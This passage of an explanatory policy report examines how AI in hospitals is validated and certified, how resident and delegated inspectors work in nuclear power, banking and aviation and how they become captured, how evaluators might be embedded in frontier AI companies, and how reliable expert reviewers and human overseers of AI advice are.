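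Hellmeier and colleagues also say that the method only works if the hospital can obtain the right answers with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. A sepsis diagnosis is already in the record, but to check whether an AI summary of a referral letter left out something important, a person has to read both the letter and the summary. Recurring validation therefore takes much less work for the prediction models it was designed for than for the text-writing tools that hospitals have adopted since.

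### Sharing the work

Probably few hospitals can manage all five steps, even for prediction models. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said that AI has to be validated where people use it, and that no American health system he knew of could do the validation needed. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* reports his remarks and describes how Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres, checks AI. A committee vets each new product, and data analysts then test it. David Newman, a senior doctor at Sanford, called the work extremely resource-intensive, and Axios adds that smaller systems could hardly sustain it.

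The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, planned a network of "assurance labs" in response. The labs would have the specialists that most hospitals lack and no commercial ties to the makers of the models they test. They would use data representing the patients of a particular region and publish the results in a standard format, like the nutrition label on food. Each lab could do most of the first step for many hospitals at once, but it couldn't run the silent trial, which depends on each hospital's live data.

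A shared test can also show whether a better product exists, which local validation does not. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. An American study in 2021 compared seven such systems from five companies. The least sensitive found 51% of the patients who needed a referral, and the most sensitive found 86%. The systems also did worse than their makers had reported. But the companies had asked for anonymity, so a hospital reading the study could not tell which system to avoid.

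Cleland and colleagues want such comparisons to name every product. The organisers would invite all companies with an approved system, use images that none of them had used in development, and fix the required performance in advance. They would repeat the comparison as new versions appeared. Only companies that agreed to publication could take part, which might keep the weakest products out, so the organisers would also publish the list of companies they had invited. A group that includes several of the same researchers has already run one open comparison in the English diabetic eye screening programme, and health officials can use the results when they buy.

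This approach suits a national screening programme well, because one purchase can affect the whole population. It suits sepsis prediction less, because results depend heavily on each hospital's routines. Even so, a hospital that chooses from three products with good published results has a better start than one that carefully tests whichever product its supplier offered.

### How many hospitals test their AI

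The newest national figures on local testing come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, and 74% had tested some for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, although the share rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy in a year, and from 44% to 57% for bias. The results depend heavily on the kind of hospital:

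| Hospitals with predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored or tested all or most after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

(Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital.)

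Belonging to a larger organisation seems to matter more than being in a city. However, the survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if only a sister hospital had done the test. The figure for system members may therefore be too high, and the gap between them and other hospitals in testing on their own patients may be smaller than the table suggests.

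There are other reasons for caution. About half of the hospitals responded, and nobody checked their answers or asked how good the tests were, so a careful silent trial and a quick look at a supplier's dashboard could both count. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, and 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias.

The survey did not ask how hospitals test generative AI, which has since become more common than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% for predictive AI. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Critical access hospitals were less likely than similar hospitals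 to have predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant. So hospitals with few analysts are adopting the kind of AI that takes the most human work to check.

### Certifying the hospital instead of the tool

Two American organisations are now trying to make local checking more uniform. The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits hospitals, began with guidance in 2025. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to ask a supplier how it tested a tool and looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's setting. After that, the hospital should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools for paperwork, and agree with the supplier on who will monitor the tool and how the hospital will hear about updates.

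In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification for healthcare organizations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it covers five areas: governance, data management, the reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them. The programme does not certify individual AI products.

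Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health system, announced in July that it was the first to pass the Joint Commission's review. The announcement lists the areas reviewed, including processes for finding bias and monitoring performance. It gives no error rate for any tool, and this kind of certificate doesn't depend on one.

The American College of Radiology's programme covers testing in more depth. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the college announced the programme on 1 December and will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. It will assess whether a radiology department tests each tool locally before accepting it, trains its staff and monitors performance continuously. Departments will also have to keep an inventory of their AI tools. Some of the tools covered are outside the FDA's rules for medical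 devices, so the programme may be the only outside scrutiny a department gets for them.

A hospital can follow a good process and still use an unsafe tool. Two hospitals might each have an AI committee, a written policy and a quarterly report on their sepsis model, yet the model flags 70% of cases at one and 33% at the other. If the assessor checks only that the committee meets and the report exists, both hospitals pass. The second hospital's committee may have read the figure every quarter without deciding how low would be too low.

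Assessing the hospital's testing process is still worthwhile, because a test of the tool is soon out of date, whereas a hospital that keeps testing can notice the next change. Certifiers could also learn a lot about the tools without testing all of them. They could pick one at random, ask for its latest local results and recalculate them from a sample of patient records. They could ask which tools the hospital has restricted or switched off because of a test. A hospital that has tested forty tools and never changed anything may have been lucky, but it is more likely that no tool could fail its tests. An assessor could also feed the monitoring software a batch of altered records, for example with a laboratory value missing, to see whether anyone notices.

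### What a small rural hospital can do

Joint Commission leaders have said that the certification should work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* A small hospital can write a policy and name a responsible person, but getting enough cases to test a model is harder. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a year and 30 of them have sepsis. If a model flags 18 of the 30, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Even after a year, the hospital can't tell whether the model meets a national requirement to flag at least half of all cases.

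Twenty such hospitals would have 600 cases, which would narrow the range to between 56% and 64%. They could share one analyst, who would run the same test at each hospital and combine the results. The combined figure could hide one hospital where the model does badly, so the analyst should also compare how often the model raises alerts at each hospital. Richwine and colleagues mention a federal programme for rural health as a possible source of money for this work.

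False alarms are much easier for a small hospital to measure, because most patients don't have the condition. In a three-month silent trial, it would see seven or eight sepsis cases but about 240 patients without sepsis. If a tool's false-alarm rate were 30% instead of the promised 6%, as with the neck-fracture model, the hospital would count about 72 false alarms instead of 14, a difference large enough to notice without a statistician.

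Some useful checks need hardly any patients. A nurse can enter a few invented patients in a test copy of the record system and see whether the model receives their laboratory results, converts the units correctly and sends the alert to someone on duty at three in the morning. The supplier can provide results from other hospitals of the same size, and a hospital should be wary of a supplier that has none. The Joint Commission and CHAI accept that the supplier may also provide the monitoring. This is better than no monitoring for a hospital without analysts. But the supplier has an interest in good results, so someone at the hospital should check a few dozen of the results against the patients' records.

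When a tool writes clinical notes, the doctor who held the consultation can check the draft while the conversation is still fresh. This takes little time, but busy doctors may come to trust the drafts too much. A colleague could sit in on twenty consultations, with the patients' permission, and compare the signed notes with what people said. If a hospital can't find the time even for that, it has a good reason to wait until a similar hospital has made the comparison.

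## Inspectors stationed at a company and inspection delegated to its staff

An oversight body can gain inside knowledge of an organisation by stationing its own staff there, or by authorising some of the organisation's employees to inspect on its behalf. For example, if a hospital can't spare anyone to check notes against consultations, an outside inspector could do it. For decades, American regulators have stationed inspectors in nuclear power and banking, and authorised company employees to inspect in aviation. Stationed inspectors are expensive and need time to learn how the organisation works. Employees already know, but they depend on the organisation they inspect for pay and promotion.

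### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island a year later. The NRC normally keeps at least two inspectors at each operating site. They work there full-time and may not own shares in the companies they inspect.

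A resident typically starts the day in the control room, reading the operators' logs and asking what changed overnight. The resident also sits in on the morning meeting where the plant's managers decide which repairs come first. The resident then chooses what to watch, perhaps a pump test or work on a backup generator, and reads the problems that workers have reported. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection.

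Federal regulations give resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees. The operator must provide them with an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

Residents gather the facts, but they don't decide alone how serious a problem is. If a finding looks more than minor, risk analysts examine it and a panel that includes headquarters staff reviews the grade. The operator can dispute the grade before it becomes final. For many equipment faults, it depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

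| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a broken pump adds risk at a rate of 6 in 100,000 a year. If it was broken for one month, it added 5 in 1,000,000, which is white, while six months would add 3 in 100,000, which is yellow. The scale is the same for every plant, but somebody has to find out when the pump failed, and a resident inspector who reads the logs every day is well placed to do that.

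Inspectors who use a common scale can still differ in how strict they are about what they write down. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that the NRC's western region had issued more than twice as many low-level findings per reactor as its southeastern region.

Inspectors on site can also fail to understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion, and that its inspectors had seen signs of the leak without recognising their importance.

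A presidential order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its reactor inspections and remove burdens it considers unnecessary, so some details of the programme may have changed.

### Examiners inside large banks

Bank regulators station far more people at each company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost around $6.2 billion. Senate investigators reported the following year that the bank had left the traders' portfolio out of its standard reports to the OCC. They also found that examiners had not followed up when other reports showed the traders breaking the bank's own risk limits. Even 65 people can read only a small part of what such a bank produces, so they depend heavily on what it chooses to show them.

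After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of the largest banks. Beim interviewed staff for the *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). It describes examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. It also describes a habit of seeking consensus that delayed decisions and weakened criticism. One person recalled seeing regulatory capture happen within three weeks.

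The New York Fed responded by putting more senior people in its teams at the banks. From 2010, a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve compared the largest banks with one another, and over the next few years officials in Washington took over much of the New York Fed's authority. The OCC introduced formal rotation for its examiners after a 2013 review by foreign supervisors.

Even after these changes, supervisors could still know about a weakness and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

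### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, but an airliner has too many parts for the agency to check them all, so it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they answered to its engineers. Since 2009, Boeing has held an authorisation as an organisation, which let its own managers select and supervise them. When investigators examined the system after the 737 MAX crashes, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked in it, overseen by an FAA office of about 45.

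The FAA and the manufacturer divide the approval of a new design into plans, and the FAA decides which to delegate to the manufacturer. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 plans to Boeing by late 2016.

The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. An early version could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at low speed, but it did not send FAA engineers the revised assessment. One faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

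The FAA was supposed to keep the riskiest work for itself. But it relied mainly on Boeing to tell it which work was risky, and Boeing had presented the MCAS software as a small addition to an existing system. In 2019, a review by American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA would probably have been more involved if it had understood what the software did. A rule for dividing reviews between a regulator and a company can fail in this way whenever the company supplies the facts that decide who does the review.

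The investigators also found that the employees faced pressure. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of those authorised to act for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that several of these employees had known about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement, but nobody had told the FAA.

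Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the employees Boeing selects and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers may not interfere with these employees' work, and the employees can contact the FAA directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA has to review new critical features before it can delegate their inspection.

In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, though they could still influence an employee's salary and place in the order of layoffs. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The failure began in Boeing's factory rather than in its design work, so the FAA sent more of its own inspectors there. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some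 finished 737 MAXs and 787s as fit to fly, a power it had earlier taken away. The two were to issue certificates in alternate weeks, which would let the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's.

### What keeps an inspector independent

Capture happens when an overseer gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. It can happen without bribes or promises of a job. An inspector who hears the company's explanations every day, likes its staff and needs their help to find anything may come to see things their way.

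The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at a site, and the OCC moves the heads of its large-bank teams after five years. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, which is the argument against rotating people too quickly.

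The earlier model of bias and noise shows why both findings matter. Suppose a new inspector has no bias but a noise variance of 8, because the site is unfamiliar. Each further year there halves the noise and adds a fixed amount to the bias. The table gives the average squared error over a whole posting.

| Length of posting | Bias grows by 0.3 a year | Bias grows by 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.0 | 6.2 |
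| 4 years | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 7 years | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 4.2 | 11.9 |

If capture happens slowly, moving inspectors every two years does more harm than leaving them in place for ten, because they spend most of each two-year posting learning about the site. A body with two inspectors at a site can reduce this harm by replacing them at different times, so that one of them always knows the site. But if capture sets in within three weeks, no practical limit on the length of postings will prevent it.

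A second review by people who don't work at the site can help even if nobody catches the drift early. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources.

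The second reviewer has to be less exposed to the company's influence than the first. At the FAA, specialists warned that the cables controlling the 737 MAX's rudder needed better protection from engine debris, but managers above them sided with Boeing.

The best evidence on pay comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for some of 473 plants. Auditors at those plants were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report a plant as meeting the pollution limit when it didn't, and the plants then polluted less. Because the three changes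 were made together, the experiment can't separate their effects. An oversight body that can afford it should adopt all three.

The evidence for protected dissent channels is weaker. NRC employees can file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues outside their chain of command reviews. Michael Peck, a former senior resident at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one in 2013. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on a newly discovered fault. The NRC disagreed and the plant kept running. The process gave Peck a written answer from people who had to consider the argument, but it can't ensure that they reach the right conclusion.

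The New York Fed had more trouble with dissent. In 2012 it fired Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. Segarra sued, alleging that she was fired for refusing to change a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case because the law that protects examiners did not cover her complaint. Segarra had also secretly recorded meetings, and in 2014 journalists published excerpts in which supervisors seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman. Examiners have less reason to make secret recordings if they believe they can safely file a formal complaint.

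### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that each frontier company give an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent.

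A team of inspectors stationed at a company could see things that a test before release can't reveal. AISI can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network. The inspectors might also learn that a worrying result appeared halfway through training, that a manager shortened a safety test to meet a deadline, or that staff had been using the model for months before its release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a research institute that tests AI for dangerous abilities, was receiving employee-like access. The update says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace. METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic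 can require it to remove confidential information.

The first results came out three weeks later. METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

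In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Publishing that disagreement counts against the idea that METR is already captured, though it is too early to know how the team will behave after two or three years.

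The redactions in METR's report are a more immediate weakness. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly mean more than one thing. An NRC resident inspector can send confidential evidence to headquarters, where other officials can check the conclusion without publishing anything. Similarly, a government reviewer with clearance could read the full version of METR's report and give a second opinion without helping Anthropic's competitors.

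Anthropic also chose its evaluators, and it can withdraw a voluntary commitment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei does want governments to require other frontier companies to do the same, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

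The strongest bill on this point, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before a company used them, even internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined the bill in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

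The evaluators would thus work for the government, and a central official would make decisions based on the facts they gathered, as in nuclear inspection. Neither the sponsors' November announcement nor the account by Hashim and colleagues specifies how many evaluators each company would have, how long a posting would last or what procedure would apply when an evaluator and a superior disagree. Amodei's September summary of the plan has evaluators report incidents but doesn't name the recipient, and it makes a great difference whether that is the company's board, a regulator or the public.

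Rotating inspectors would also be harder than in nuclear power. A resident inspector who moves to another plant brings useful experience and few valuable secrets, but an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI might know exactly what Anthropic removed from METR's report. A government body could send evaluators back to headquarters for a year between companies, but it would need more staff, and the evaluators would lose some up-to-date knowledge.

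How auditors are paid is also a problem. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A draft bill from Anthropic would let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition is too weak on its own, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as an ethics board that depends on sponsors' fees. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them to companies, as in Gujarat, would be safer.

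### How many people it would take

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing systems, including those for aviation and for cyber-security at nuclear plants. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could do the more routine work, such as checking a company's management procedures.

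They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff, with up to a dozen people to examine a single threat in depth. They call these figures rough. They scaled other agencies' staffing to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion, and they acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how much auditing it needs.

A simple calculation gives a similar number. Suppose five frontier companies each need a dozen auditors for each of four threats: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. That makes 240 auditors, not counting the people who review their work.

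An overseer could manage with fewer staff by stationing only generalists at the companies. Six at each company would take 30 staff. A shared group of 48 specialists, 12 for each threat, could visit the companies in turn, and 20 reviewers at headquarters could grade the findings, for a total of 98. This resembles the NRC's division between resident inspectors and visiting specialists. It would work less well if several companies finished new models in the same month, because the specialists could visit only one company at a time.

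The technical skill of these people matters as much as their number. Stein and colleagues found that specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the FDA, which assesses complex products directly. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors had access to the plant but didn't understand what the deposits meant. An evaluator who can open every file in an AI company but can't tell a failed training run from a dangerous one would have the same problem.

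Stationing inspectors is much less practical at the organisations that use AI, because there are so many of them. Putting two inspectors in each of 600 hospitals would take 1,200 people. A hospital's own safety officer could instead check the 200 letters in each language as the agency's delegate. The experience with Boeing suggests that the agency should approve the officer's appointment, re-read some of the letters itself and let the officer contact its staff directly. It should also have a say before the hospital cuts the officer's pay or abolishes the post.

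## How reliable expert review of individual cases is

Every arrangement described so far relies at some point on a person who judges whether one system is safe enough for one use. That person may be a hospital's safety officer, a member of an ethics board or a specialist at a national agency. Case review is worthwhile only if these reviewers notice what a standard evaluation misses and would usually reach the same decision as a colleague with the same file. The evidence on both points is less encouraging than most oversight plans assume.

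### What the reviewer receives

In nuclear power, military aviation and now AI, the reviewer often receives a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply the format to a government that wants AI to help it choose suppliers. Normally two officials score each company's bid separately and settle their differences by discussion or through a third person. In the pilot, the OpenAI model GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials. The safety case has four parts:

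| Part | What it contains in this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | An official and the AI evaluate bids at least as safely, fairly and reliably as two officials |
| Argument | Nobody knows the correct scores, so the new pair should be no less consistent than the old pair, and its inconsistency should stay below 5% |
| Evidence | On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 2.8% for the AI and an official, and 3.0% for two officials |
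| Context | Government tenders under existing purchasing rules, with an official still scoring every bid |

The results of standard evaluations belong under evidence, facts about the site belong mainly under context, and the reasons a general result applies at that site belong under argument. For the bilingual hospital, the evidence would be the national agency's result of 2.1 omissions per hundred letters, and the context would include the 30% of letters in a second language. The argument would then need to include a reason why a test with only 1% of its letters in that language is good enough for this hospital. The test is not good enough, and a reviewer can see that from the written case.

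The tender example also shows that a safety case can look tidy and still leave out a lot. If GPT-4o and the official both prefer well-written bids to good ones, their scores will be consistent but they will pick the wrong supplier. The 5% limit would also allow GPT-4o and an official to be clearly less consistent than two officials.

A more serious problem is that the AI and the official scored the test bids independently, whereas in use the AI gives the official its assessment and reasons. An official who reads these first may go along with them. Inconsistency would then fall while the evaluation got worse. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the government can safely adopt the system goes further than their evidence.

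Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case that cost about £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. According to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

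Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the original manufacturers wrote the Nimrod's safety case, and that very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. The review recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. At the bilingual hospital, this would mean asking the specialists who read the summaries to help write the case. The review also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", because authors who set out to show that something is safe tend to succeed. Better writing may not be enough, though. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack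 of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

### How far experts disagree

Some of the best evidence on disagreement comes from asylum decisions, because American immigration courts assign cases to judges largely by chance. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. With cases assigned this way, differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain such a gap.

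The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in disability benefits. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that about 23% of applicants for American disability insurance were marginal cases, whose outcome could depend on which examiner handled their application.

In a noise audit, many professionals judge the same case without seeing one another's answers, so differences between cases can't explain their disagreement. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company. The company's executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters set a price for each. The median difference between two underwriters' prices was 55% of their average, as when one chose $9,500 and the other $16,700. Executives had typically expected about 10%.

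Committees disagree too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, even though several reviewers had read each paper. The reviewers were qualified people doing their job, as were the members of the ethics boards that exempted or rejected the same study.

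An oversight body could run its own noise audit by slipping the same eight files into the normal work of ten reviewers. That would take 80 reviews, but without it the body can't know how much its decisions depend on who reviews the case.

The same holds for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe uses. The table compares reviewers whose misses are unrelated with reviewers whose shared blind spot makes them all miss the same 10% of unsafe uses.

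| | One reviewer | Majority of three | Any one of three can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 20% missed | 10.4% missed | 0.8% missed |
| Shared blind spot | 20% missed | 13.1% missed | 10.1% missed |

Letting any one reviewer stop a use also blocks more safe uses. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of safe uses, independently of one another, together they will stop about 27%. And reviewers are likely to miss the same problems if they trained together, read the same supplier's file or ask the same AI model for help.

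### When experts check an AI's work

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person oversees the result. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule that an agency can get round by having somebody click "approve". Others give an official the final say. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs everything else that matters.

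Green concludes that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, because they follow wrong advice and overrule good advice. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look supervised and moves the blame to a junior official. Green would instead require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

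Most of Green's evidence concerns older systems that produce a score or an alert. In newer trials, professionals working with language models still over-relied on them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 23 percentage points.

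Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the difference is large. It matters for safety cases because they also contain many supporting references.

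People also defer to AI more in some cases than in others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, and told some that another teacher had given the mark and others that an AI had. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the teachers, more than 1,300 of them in Greece, were less likely to correct a mark that was too harsh if they thought it came from an AI. The label made little difference when the mark was too generous. An audit that counted only how often teachers overruled the AI could miss this pattern, leaving some students with marks that are too low.

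Experienced reviewers are less easily misled by wrong AI suggestions, but choosing them doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In the Greek experiment, the teachers who challenged harsh AI marks least were the younger ones, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. An agency that recruits reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI may therefore get people who are less likely to challenge it.

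Explanations aren't a dependable remedy either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a wrong answer from the model hindered doctors' diagnoses, and showing them its reasoning did not reduce the effect. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. Making people decide before they see the AI's advice also helps, but it is no guarantee, since Chanda's physicians did decide first.

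People can also trust AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a person with an AI may well do better than a person alone but still be a poor safeguard against the AI's mistakes. An oversight body that relies on reviewers to catch those mistakes has to measure how many they catch.

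### Does checking mean redoing the work?

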